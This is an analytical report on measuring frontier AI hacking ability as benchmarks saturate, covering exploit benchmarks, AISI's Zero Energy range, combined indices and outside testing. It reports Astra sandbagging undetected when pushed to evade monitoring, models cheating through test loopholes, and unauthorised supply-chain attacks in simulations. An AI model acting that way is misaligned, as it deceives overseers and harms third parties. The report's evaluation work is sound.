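Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is 8% if all captured flags count but 31% if only those captured through the intended flaw do. The second measure makes comparisons fairer, because some tasks contain an easier flaw that a model may already know. But Wang and colleagues found that in the other captures, models had often noticed a more powerful flaw nearby, and had occasionally given up on the assigned flaw and searched for new ones. This is direct evidence of ability for a threshold that concerns finding flaws, so testers should publish both counts and examine the unintended successes.

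The judge needs checking too. Wang and colleagues compared two AI judges with human verdicts on 58 runs. The judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with the humans every time, but the one based on Opus 4.6 wrongly accepted 2 of the 28 runs that had used an unrelated flaw. Only the Opus 4.6 judge assessed Mythos Preview. At the same error rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would have used an unrelated flaw, and it would still lead without them.

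### When a score is too high and too low at once

A test can give a model credit it didn't earn while also failing to draw out its full ability. The observed score is then

score = *a* − *m* + *f*

where *a* is the share of tasks the model could solve honestly with good elicitation, *m* is the share it could have solved but didn't, and *f* is the share on which it got credit without an honest solution. A score of 50% could come from a model with an *a* of 50% and no errors, or from one with an *a* of 70%, an *m* of 30% and an *f* of 10%. The score alone can't distinguish these cases.

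ExploitGym's first published results had both errors. Some captured flags came from unintended flaws. The judge removed those flags, but that did not correct for the two-hour limit, which cut off Mythos Preview on 24% of tasks. In a separate run, the model was still finding new exploits well after two hours.

OpenAI's newer version of ExploitBench shows why a developer can't assume that errors in a score will cancel out. Using recent flaws reduced the risk of contamination, but the turn limit still lowered Sol's score. Astra appears to be seven times as successful as Sol if Sol's score is 5.5%, but only about three and a half times if it is 11.5%. A developer that corrected only for contamination would have underestimated Sol and overestimated Astra's improvement over it.

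Testers should close leaks and shortcuts before they increase the time, tokens or attempts allowed, because a larger budget also gives the model more chances to cheat. They then need to reread the transcripts. If a model cheated on a task, they should rerun it with the loophole closed and the rules stated clearly, since METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often models cheat.

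## Replacing a saturated suite

Once a developer has confirmed that a suite is saturated, it needs another way to tell its strongest models apart. It can write harder tasks, build a simulated network, combine several tests on one scale, or get more information out of tasks that models already solve. Some of these options cost far more than others, and even an expensive test can become saturated quickly.

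### Harder tasks built on known flaws

CyberGym is among the largest hacking benchmarks, with 1,507 past flaws in real software. The model reads a description of a flaw and must write something that makes the program crash. The crash counts only if it doesn't also happen on the patched version, which is meant to confirm that the model hit the right flaw. The research group Epoch AI reviewed this and other hacking tests in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It judged about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions too vague to identify the flaw and so took 95% as the highest achievable score.

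Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially saturated, despite its size. Even 95% is probably too high a threshold for saturation on this benchmark. Epoch AI notes that the prompt doesn't make it very clear that only the described flaw counts. Anthropic has reported that leading models crash the program at least 95% of the time when any flaw counts, so most of the remaining failures may come from triggering the wrong flaw.

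ExploitGym starts roughly where CyberGym stops. The model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and must turn these into an exploit that runs code with unauthorized privileges. The 898 tasks cover the Linux kernel, Chrome's V8 engine, and ordinary programs such as FFmpeg and OpenSSL. Wang and colleagues took most of the flaws in ordinary programs from CyberGym's collection, so ExploitGym is much harder partly because it sets a harder task on the same flaws. The table shows how many tasks each of four models solved through the intended flaw in May 2026, with a two-hour limit.

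| Model | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | All tasks (898) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 (17%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 (13%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 (6%) |
| Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 (2%) |

The highest achievable score is well below 100%, so these scores are closer to the ceiling than they look. Wang and colleagues didn't limit the tasks to flaws that let an attacker run code. They told Epoch AI privately that they estimated 60–70% of the flaws allow this with standard defences switched off. If 65% is right, about 584 tasks are solvable, and Mythos Preview solved 27% of them.

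OpenAI reported that Astra had scored 42.4% on ExploitGym by September. OpenAI uses a version with 869 tasks, which may have a slightly different ceiling. If the ceiling is still about 65%, Astra has already solved roughly two-thirds of the tasks that any model could solve.

A suite like this takes a lot of work to build and is expensive to run. For V8, Wang and colleagues collected 403 candidate flaws and kept the 185 they could validate. They also rebuilt every ordinary program without the checks that stop it at the first memory error, since those checks would have blocked any exploit. Running GPT-5.5 on all 898 tasks cost about $31,000, an average of $34.55 per task.

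The design does let testers extend the suite's life with little effort by switching on defences such as address randomisation, which hides where a program keeps its code and data. Wang and colleagues found that standard defences substantially reduced success rates, but not to zero. A developer could therefore get a harder test from the same flaws, although the defences may make some previously solvable tasks impossible.

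SRE-Bench, the private test of working out what compiled programs do, has less room left for higher scores. Astra scored 99.2% with four attempts per file, leaving only about two of the 262 files unsolved. It scored 88.0% on single attempts, so the test can still measure reliability. A stricter rule would credit a model only for files it solved on all four attempts. If every file were equally hard, Astra would score about 60% under that rule. The stricter rule would help a developer whose threat model depends on an attacker rarely failing, but it wouldn't show whether the model could solve harder problems.

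### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

A developer can also use cyber ranges, which test whether a model can combine many skills over a long attack. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range, though it averaged only 22 steps. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol was finishing the range in most of its attempts.

AISI warned in April that ranges without defences would soon stop distinguishing between the strongest models. Its range The Last Ones had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI had planted weaknesses for models to find. AISI then began building harder ranges, and Zero Energy is the hardest so far.

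Zero Energy represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. Designing, building and securing it took five months. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the network as having separate corporate, management and research sections. Its protections include a dedicated machine for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated security software on the computers.

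AISI didn't plant a route through this network. The model started on a machine with network access but no login details, and AISI told it only the objective, which was to recover the scrambled form of the main administrator's password in the research section. That would give the model control of the Windows systems there.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports results for three OpenAI models. Costs and times are medians per successful run.

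| Model | Successful runs | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly objects to some coverage that contrasted this time with the five months spent building the test, because building a test and passing it are different jobs. A fair comparison would need the time human attackers take on the same network.

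According to Zorz, the models succeeded by forming hypotheses about the hardened services, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen such behaviour in its earlier ranges. It thinks the results support OpenAI's Critical classification, particularly the condition that a model can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal.

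Several limits narrow what the result can support:

- **Safeguards.** AISI switched off the cyber safeguards that apply in public use.
- **Defenders.** No person or AI was watching the network and responding. The range therefore didn't test whether the models could avoid detection or keep their access.
- **Starting position.** A misconfigured router let the models fake connections from inside the network. They could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines on its edge.
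- **Realism.** The network was small, with no cloud systems, real users or outdated clutter. AISI had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects login secrets, because it worked badly in the simulation. The systems also lacked security updates from September onwards.

The router error matters most for interpreting the success rate because it effectively gave the models a foothold. The range is therefore much better evidence of the ability to move through a hardened network than of the ability to break into one. Some of the other limits could have made the task easier or harder. For example, a small network gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search.

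The error also affects what AISI can learn from the range in future. AISI hadn't planted a route, so it couldn't know beforehand that one existed. If all three models had failed, AISI couldn't have told whether they lacked the ability or the network was too secure for anyone. The Astra models' success shows that Sol failed at something possible, though Thesis9 reports AISI's caution that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. But if AISI repairs the router, it will again not know whether the outer part of the network can be broken into. It plans separate tests that start outside the network and from a foothold inside it, which should at least show where a model gets stuck.

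Zero Energy separates Sol from both Astra models, but its success rate can't separate the two Astra models from each other. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

Running the range is cheap compared with building it. At the median price, a dozen runs with GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2,000. AISI may be able to keep the range useful for longer by adding live defenders, ending a run when the model sets off too many alarms, or restoring the missing protections. Each change would cost less than a new network, but scores from before and after the change wouldn't be comparable.

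### Putting many tests on one scale

A developer can also combine results from easy and hard tests, so that it still has a usable measure when one of them saturates. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI applies this idea to about fifteen hacking benchmarks, treating a whole benchmark much as an exam board would treat a question. A common form of the model is

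expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and *α* is how sharply scores rise with capability. When *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50%. A program finds the values that best fit all the published scores. Two models with no test in common can still be compared if other models' scores link their tests.

The formula shows why near-saturated tests can hide a large difference in capability. Suppose two models have capabilities of 3 and 4, and *α* is 1. On a test with a difficulty of 0, they score 95% and 98%, a gap too small to detect with a 40-task suite. On a test with a difficulty of 4, they score 27% and 50%.

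In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert CTF tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, gentic.news reported. On The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 completed 2 of 10 runs and Mythos Preview completed 3. Some commentators concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated how much Mythos Preview's hacking ability had improved.

Epoch AI found two problems with this conclusion. Many of the benchmarks in the comparison were close to saturated, and some of the results came from an early internal checkpoint of Mythos Preview. That checkpoint really was about as capable as GPT-5.5, but the version Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April was stronger.

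The stronger version did better on harder tests. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, in 3 of 10. The Decoder reports that no other model had finished Cooling Tower. With so few attempts, neither lead over GPT-5.5 is conclusive on its own. If the models were equally able, gaps this large in Mythos Preview's favour would occur about 8% of the time on The Last Ones and 11% on Cooling Tower. But Mythos Preview was also ahead on ExploitGym, and far ahead of every public model on ExploitBench.

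On the Cyber-ECI, Epoch AI puts the April version about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap a little, so the index is evidence for the ranking but not conclusive, and the hard individual tests are more persuasive.

An index like this costs very little because it reuses scores that others have published, and it outlasts any single benchmark. But it needs a steady supply of harder tests, because it can't put an upper limit on the ability of a model that tops every test it includes. Someone must also estimate each test's ceiling. Epoch AI used 65% for ExploitGym and found that any value of 50% or more gave similar results.

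Combining tests into a single capability number can also hide differences between skills. For example, Mythos Preview solved more ExploitGym tasks than GPT-5.5 overall but fewer on the Linux kernel. The underlying scores also follow different rules, with some based on one attempt per task and others counting a success in any of 8, 12 or 16 attempts.

The largest gap in the index is the ability to find new flaws, which is central to OpenAI's Critical threshold. Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for this ability, so it looked at public records of serious flaws from 21 organisations. The number of flaws was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May, after Mythos Preview became available to companies securing their software. However, Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in usage credits, so the increase may reflect more searching rather than a more capable model.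 In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

A model's position on the index also doesn't, by itself, show whether the model has reached a capability threshold. To find where the threshold falls on the index, a developer would need models that experts had already placed above and below the threshold by other means.

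### Learning more from tasks that models already solve

Developers can get more information from an existing suite by recording how much time and money each success takes. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved Zero Energy in every completed run, but the newer model took about a third of the time and cost about 60% less. These savings meaningfully increase the danger in a threat model where criminals run many attacks at once, but the success rate doesn't reflect them.

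Dollars and hours are imperfect units because a company can cut its prices or add faster chips without changing the model. Token counts are more stable. GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens per success. But token counts are hard to compare between developers, because models divide text differently and do different amounts of work per token.

Efficiency can also rank models badly if testers look at it alone. The costs that Wang and colleagues published for ExploitGym make it possible to work out the total spending per success:

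| Model | Tasks solved | Average cost per task | Total cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | $34.55 | $259 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | $25.43 | $423 |
| Opus 4.7 | 7 | $3.40 | $436 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15 | $21.76 | $1,303 |

Measured by cost per success, Opus 4.7 is nearly as good as GPT-5.4, which solved almost eight times as many tasks. Opus 4.7's attempts averaged 14 minutes, against 104 minutes for GPT-5.4, so its failures cost little. Cost per success is therefore most useful for comparing models that solve the same tasks, as the two Astra models did.

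The transcript, the full record of how a model solved a task, is a richer source of information. An expert hacker and a lucky beginner can capture the same flag in very different ways. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, AISI and five other institutions, tests whether such differences can predict performance on harder tasks.

The researchers recreated saturation using older models and benchmarks. For each half-year, they took the models from the previous half-year as references with known capabilities. A task counted as saturated if the three best reference models all solved it. They then tried to predict each newer model's capability on the remaining, harder tasks, using only its transcripts from saturated tasks it had solved, so they couldn't infer capability from the number of correct answers. They measured the models'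 true capability by applying item response theory to the harder tasks.

The best method was pairwise judging, in which a language model compares two transcripts at a time and estimates which came from the more capable model. Its mean squared error across 16 newer models was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that assigned every new model the average capability of the reference models. The study's headline 5.3-fold improvement is the ratio of these two errors.

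Squared errors exaggerate the gain. In the original units, the typical error fell from about 1.17 to 0.51, a factor of 2.3. If capability on this scale follows the formula above with *α* at 1, an error of 0.51 would turn a true success rate of 50% into a prediction of about 38% or 62%. Such a prediction could help a developer decide which models need closer testing, but it is too imprecise to determine whether a model near a threshold has crossed it.

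The method worked well for hacking, where the tasks were capture-the-flag puzzles from Cybench and InterCode. Pairwise judging had an error of 0.26 on these tasks, compared with 1.39 for the baseline. Simpler methods, such as measuring the length and style of transcripts or scoring each transcript separately, did little better than the baseline or slightly worse.

Judges needed to see both the model's reasoning and its use of tools. Hiding the reasoning raised the error on hacking tasks from 0.20 to 0.75, and hiding the tool use raised it to 0.79. This gives developers an advantage over outsiders, who usually can't see the full reasoning of closed models. Pairwise judging did beat the baseline on all six closed models tested with reasoning hidden, but only for coding.

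The method failed badly when reasoning models first appeared in early 2025. On maths tasks, its error was 6.20 for these models, compared with 0.24 for other new models. It placed the reasoning models 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. Under the same assumption about *α*, it would have predicted a success rate of 5–11% for a model whose true rate was 50%.

A developer using this method to rule out a capability would therefore have been falsely reassured just as models improved sharply. The researchers suspect the error arose because the new type of model changed the relationship between what a transcript looks like and what the model can do. Greater capability alone doesn't seem to have been the cause, because in the main tests the error didn't grow as new models moved further ahead of the references. A developer can't know in advance whether its next model will also change that relationship.

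The study also checked its predictions about hacking against harder puzzles rather than attacks on protected networks, so its accuracy might not carry over to the abilities described in a Critical threshold. Transcript comparison is still worth adding to a saturated suite because it needs no new tasks. A surprisingly high estimate would be a good reason to start expensive tests sooner, though a low one shouldn't be a reason to skip them.

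### Whether test-building can keep pace

In *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (July 2026), Constantin wrote that models were learning to hack faster than anyone could build tests for them. The lifetimes of recent suites largely support this. In the table, a suite's lifetime runs from its first published score until the leading model was at or near the ceiling.

| Test | First score | At or near the ceiling | Lifetime |
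|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's professional CTF set, rebuilt in 2025 | August 2025 | April 2026 | 8 months |
| ExploitBench | May 2026 | September 2026 | 4 months |
| OpenAI's 63 harder CTF puzzles | July 2026 | July 2026 | None |
| SRE-Bench, with four attempts | September 2026 | September 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | December 2026 | None |
| ExploitGym | May 2026 | Not yet | Over 4 months |

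This sample is biased toward saturated tests, because a test attracts attention when models beat it. Irregular's FrontierCyber, for example, still has a category in which Astra solved nothing. A test with a lifetime of "none" can still be useful. Zero Energy and SRE-Bench both showed a large difference between Sol and Astra, but they couldn't measure much improvement beyond Astra.

How much longer ExploitGym stays useful depends heavily on its ceiling. If the odds of success keep growing as they did between Mythos Preview in May and Astra in September, the leading model would reach 95% of the maximum around March 2027 if the ceiling is 65%, or about July if it is 100%. These dates are rough because OpenAI's version and test conditions differ from the original, but even the later one would give the benchmark a useful life of little more than a year.

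If suites take five months to build and last four, a tester must start a new one every four months, about a month before finishing the previous one, to avoid a gap. A large developer or a government institute can afford this. Choosing the right difficulty is harder. AISI estimates that, at high token limits, the length of task that leading models can complete has been doubling every 40 to 50 days. At that rate, it would grow roughly 8 to 13 times during the five months of construction.

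AISI earlier estimated that leading models could complete tasks that take a person 14 hours, with an 80% success rate. A suite begun at that point would need tasks of about 110 to 190 hours to be challenging when it opened. To stay challenging for another four months, it would need tasks that take a person roughly four to nine months of full-time work. Few testers could pay experts to solve many tasks of that length, so most would struggle to confirm that the tasks were possible. The trend may not hold, but a suite designed to challenge today's best model will almost certainly be too easy by the time it opens.

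Tasks drawn from current software avoid part of this problem and can keep pace with improving models better than a fixed suite can. Developers of browsers and operating systems keep finding and fixing flaws, so a tester can assemble a fresh set every few months, as OpenAI did with 20 recent V8 flaws. Searching for unknown flaws in up-to-date products avoids more of the problem, because the search gets harder as developers improve the products.

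Changing the test makes scores hard to compare over time. A model may score lower than its predecessor because the new items are harder. Testers can correct for this by running a few older models on each new set, which also provides the links that item response theory needs to put the sets on a common scale. At least one of those models should be one that experts have judged to be below the threshold. If it passes, a pass is weak evidence that a model has crossed the threshold.

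The old suite can still rank models that are behind the leaders. In July, AISI tested the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 70 of its narrow hacking tasks, with five attempts each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. It performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier.

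## Bringing in experts and outside testers

Models quickly saturate automated test suites, and a score alone can't show whether a model has defeated the protections that matter. Human experts can choose current, well-protected software as a target and check what a model achieved against it. Some of these experts work for the developer, and others for outside firms or government institutes.

The term "red-teaming" is often used for three separate jobs. Ability testers try to find the most a model can do, usually with its safeguards switched off. Safeguard testers look for ways past the refusals and filters on the public version. In evidence review, outsiders judge whether a developer's methods and results support its conclusions, as METR did with part of Anthropic's risk report.

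Testing a model's safeguards is no substitute for testing its capabilities. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), four private organisations tried to get past Astra's safeguards, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. That is encouraging evidence about the safeguards, but it doesn't show what Astra could do for someone who stole the model and removed them.

Evidence review suits tests that outsiders can't run. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives the example of gpt-oss, which the company released with open weights. OpenAI fine-tuned the model to see how dangerous an attacker could make it, which took infrastructure that few outsiders have. Outside assessors spent several weeks examining the methods and results, and OpenAI changed its fine-tuning process in response. A review like this can expose weak reasoning,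 but only testing a model's abilities produces new evidence about what it can do.

### How OpenAI's experts tested Astra

In most AI-assisted security research, a human expert guides the model by suggesting ideas, pointing it at parts of a program they know well and stopping it from following dead ends. OpenAI barred its in-house experts from doing this when they tested Astra, and let them supervise only to keep the test safe and to check results. The rule fits the Critical definition, which requires a model to work "without human intervention", but it means the test probably understates what a skilled person could achieve with Astra's help.

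Astra ran in the standard version of Codex, with web access and up to 64 subagents, extra agents that the main one can run in parallel. OpenAI gave it a goal, the source code and builds of the target software, and common research tools such as debuggers. The targets included a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer.

Astra found several previously unknown flaws in the browser and built a working exploit chain after 29 hours. The chain escaped the sandbox, which normally confines a web page's code, and ran commands on the computer itself. The experts then found that the browser build it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the official release that ordinary users have. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to that release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. An automatic grader that checked only whether the commands had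 run would have counted the first chain as a success against a fully protected browser.

On the operating system, Astra took less than 12 hours to build an exploit that turns an ordinary user account into one with full control. An attacker would first need another way onto the machine. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that Astra had combined several flaws in this exploit, but in the system card two days later it wrote that Astra had found several and used one. Chaining flaws is usually harder than exploiting a single one, so the second account describes a somewhat smaller feat.

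Both exploits are strong rule-in evidence. Astra could not have memorised flaws that nobody had reported, and the official release of a browser is about as realistic a target as a laboratory can offer. However, OpenAI doesn't state how many targets Astra attempted. If it attempted only two, its true success rate on similar software is probably at least 22%, by the bound for perfect scores. If it attempted 20 and succeeded on two, the best estimate is 10%.

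OpenAI also does not report a run of GPT-5.6 Sol under the same conditions, so it is hard to tell how much of the success came from the new model and how much from 64 subagents and nearly two days of work.

### Irregular's three suites

The outside firm Irregular also tested Astra on real systems, but with a design that allows comparisons between models. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains that reports of newly found flaws are a poor measure of progress because the findings depend on the choice of system, tools and operator, and on luck. Also, once someone discloses a flaw, no later model can be the first to find it.

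For each FrontierCyber challenge, Irregular sets up a real system, such as a phone, a database or a network, without planting any flaws in it. Irregular sets the objective, starting access, tools and budget, and the model chooses its own approach. The model proves success by recovering a hidden value that it can reach only by achieving the objective.

Irregular also looks for partial progress. For example, it installed an app with a distinctive name on one phone. A browser has no legitimate way to learn which other apps are on a phone, so if that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past the browser's limits, even if it never completes the task.

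Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, and Sol solved 34. The gap is 23 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8 points if the challenges are independent, so the improvement is well beyond chance. Some challenges use older software with known flaws, so the 86 should not be read as a count of zero-days.

The new flaws that Astra did find were serious. One let an attacker with network access to a widely used open-source database run commands on its server. Another let a phone app change or delete text messages when it had permission only to read them. Astra also ran its own code inside a common browser, but Irregular had switched off that browser's sandbox, so a real attacker would still have needed a way to escape it.

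Astra solved none of the seven Elite challenges, the hardest ones. As calculated earlier, its true success rate on them could still be as high as 35%. Sol also solved none, but this is almost no evidence about whether Elite challenges are harder for Sol than the rest. If Sol's success rate on them were 17%, the same as on Hard challenges, it would fail all seven 27% of the time. Astra solved 39% of the Hard challenges, and at that rate it would fail all seven Elite challenges only 3% of the time. The Elite challenges are therefore probably harder for Astra than the Hard ones, or some have no solution.

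Irregular's difficulty labels are uncertain. The challenges have no planted flaw, so nobody knows the solutions in advance, and Irregular predicts difficulty from features such as how closely experts have already examined the code. Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones, so the labels didn't predict which challenges it would find harder. Irregular advises drawing conclusions from the whole suite rather than from any one challenge, and it seems sensible to be just as cautious about a category of seven challenges.

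CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can plan and carry out a long attack in stages and recover from mistakes. Astra solved 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once, and Sol solved 6. Two equally able models would produce a gap at least this large in Astra's favour by chance about 15% of the time. The average success rates, 59% for Astra and 27% for Sol, are more informative because they use every attempt. They also show that Astra was far from reliable on scenarios it could solve.

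Irregular's suite of short Atomic challenges is nearly saturated. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that success on the hard tier was near zero until mid-2025 and reached about 60% by late that autumn. Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges at least once. It scored 100% on the suite's skills other than evasion, so the two challenges it never solved must both test evasion.

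The same suite also gives a rough idea of how much scores vary. In September, Irregular put Sol at 94% on network attack, 85% on finding and exploiting flaws, and 51% on evasion. The figures OpenAI published for Sol in July were four to six points higher. Whether the challenges changed or the runs differed, Astra's one-point lead over Sol on evasion is too small to be evidence that it is better at evasion.

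### Whether Irregular's results conflict with OpenAI's

OpenAI concluded that Astra can exploit hardened software without help, while Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. They tested Astra under very different conditions, so the two findings do not necessarily conflict.

| | OpenAI's expert-led test | Irregular's FrontierCyber |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | A browser, a kernel and possibly others | 226 challenges on real software and hardware |
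| Public internet | Available | Not available |
| Effort | Up to 64 subagents, with 41 hours on the browser | A budget fixed in advance for each challenge |
| Main purpose | Finding the strongest performance | Comparing models on equal terms |
| Hardened targets | Working exploits for both named targets | No success on fully hardened targets |

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends different set-ups for testing the most a system can do and for comparing systems. The first kind of test should use the best tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have. A comparison should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, even though this can understate what the best model can do. A model can therefore succeed in the first kind of test and fail in the second without contradiction, since the failure shows only that it fell short under those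 fixed conditions.

The two sets of browser results are broadly consistent. In Irregular's test, Astra ran code inside a browser with its sandbox turned off. In OpenAI's test, where it had more resources, it also escaped the sandbox.

Irregular's results are more relevant to OpenAI's requirement that a Critical model can exploit "many" hardened systems. If the Elite challenges are typical of such systems, Astra would fail all seven less than 1% of the time if it could defeat half of hardened systems under Irregular's conditions, and 21% of the time if it could defeat a fifth. A fifth of the world's hardened systems would still be many, so Irregular's results are compatible with a Critical finding.

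However, they don't support that finding on this point. The Elite category may not match what Irregular means by "fully hardened", and neither company has published how many fully hardened targets Astra attempted. Without that number, nobody can calculate a bound for fully hardened targets. OpenAI's evidence for "many" therefore comes from its own tests, mainly those on the browser and the kernel. AISI's later results on its Zero Energy range concern the definition's other condition, which covers novel attacks.

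Irregular could largely settle the question by giving Astra the same hardened targets with OpenAI's tools, web access and several days to work. If Astra then succeeded, the earlier failures came from the set-up, but if it still failed, Irregular's targets are probably harder than OpenAI's. Irregular doesn't report its budget for each challenge or whether Astra could use subagents, although OpenAI's playbook asks testers to disclose such details. Publishing them would narrow the possible explanations even without a new experiment.

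### The access that outside testers need

The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes outside testing as a way to confirm a developer's claims, bring independent methods and add expertise. How well it does these depends on the access the developer grants. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into three parts: what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them and how long they have. They warn that shallow access leads to false negatives, in which testers miss a dangerous capability that the model has.

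Testers first need to know which version of the model they have. They often get an early checkpoint, and the model may change before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists other problems, including low usage limits, mid-test updates and providers that switch to a weaker version when their servers are busy. Outsiders can do little to detect such a switch, which could turn a pass into a fail. The developer should keep one labelled version available for the whole test and confirm afterwards that the testers used it.

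Ability testing also requires a helpful-only model, or at least one without the filters used in public. SecureBio received a helpful-only version of Astra for its biology tests, along with versions that had safeguards. Charnock and colleagues still class this as "black-box" access, because testers see only the model's outputs and perhaps its reasoning. They propose three levels:

| Level | What testers get | When it might be suitable |
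|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Outputs only, with little background information | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Some internal data and fine-tuning, with substantial information | A large jump in capability |
| AL3 | Full access to the model's internals, with comprehensive information | A step change, or a release that depends on the results |

Testers can measure rare answers more precisely when they can see a model's internal data. Suppose a model gives a dangerous correct answer 1% of the time. A tester who sees only outputs needs about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it once. If the tester can also see the probabilities the model assigns to each token, they can calculate the chance of a short answer directly. This helps much less with hacking, where a success may involve thousands of steps and the best check is to run the exploit.

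Internal access may become more valuable as models get better at hiding what they can do. OpenAI found that when it pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught. OpenAI has not reported Astra doing this unprompted in its capability tests. But testers who can read only a model's outputs and reasoning would have trouble ruling it out, while testers who can also fine-tune the model might recover the missing performance.

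Deeper access creates risks for the developer. Testers could use token probabilities to work out details of the model's design, and a leak of their fine-tuning data could help criminals. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers keep the model on their own servers and let testers either run approved operations through a controlled interface or work on site. These measures reduce the risk of theft but take staff time to set up.

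Developers have often given outside testers little time, although time is the simplest thing to give. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues write that testers with less than about three weeks usually can't design new tests, build tools for the model or repeat failed runs. They have to rely on simple prompts and existing benchmarks, which are the tests most likely to be saturated.

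Astra's browser exploit took 41 hours, so a tester with one week could fit in only four such runs one after another. Running them in parallel would save time, but experts would still have to check each result and correct mistakes such as the incomplete build. The main argument for a short testing period is that a longer one delays the release, and the model may change in the meantime. A developer could avoid some of the delay by starting outside tests on early checkpoints and repeating only the most important tests at the end.

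### Who can publish, and who pays

Outside testing is a better check on a developer if testers can publish results the developer doesn't like. OpenAI requires outside assessors to sign non-disclosure agreements, and it reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. According to excerpts from its contracts, the outputs of unreleased models are confidential. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have published reports after such a review, so the terms don't prevent publication altogether. But readers can't know what a developer asked testers to leave out.

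Some of the excerpted terms let researchers publish results from a publicly released model without approval. This is of limited use for testing ability, because the public version has safeguards and testers who repeat their work on it may measure those instead. A better arrangement would limit the developer's veto to security and trade secrets, and require the published report to state whether the developer removed anything.

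OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, and some decline. It says that no payment depends on the results. This removes the most direct incentive to give a favorable assessment, but a firm that wants to test the next model still has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Refusing payment would not solve this, since OpenAI also controls access to the models.

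Irregular's report on Astra is a weak test of the firm's independence. The finding that Astra failed against fully hardened targets goes against OpenAI's classification, but it is also reassuring about the product. A better test would be a case where a paid firm found a dangerous capability that the developer had ruled out, and published the finding before release.

### Private firms and government institutes

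Developers already use both kinds of tester. In survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI reported that American and British government institutes had tested its o3 model for hacking and biological risks. Pattern Labs, a private organisation now called Irregular, also tested the model's hacking skills. METR, another private organisation, and the British institute both tested its ability to work autonomously.

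A government institute doesn't need a developer's fees, and it can publish under its own name. In September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a victim through its suppliers, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The finding concerned Astra's behaviour rather than its ability, but it was unwelcome to OpenAI, which had just described Astra as better aligned than its predecessor.

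Private firms can specialise. Irregular, for example, has built racks of phones that it can reset between runs, and it would make little sense for every institute to build its own. Firms that work for several developers can also compare models from different companies, although Charnock and colleagues warn that such firms might carry one company's trade secrets to another. Outside testing of frontier models still depends largely on developers' discretion, as *Frontier AI Auditing* notes, so a publicly funded institute without legal powers can lose its access much as a firm can.

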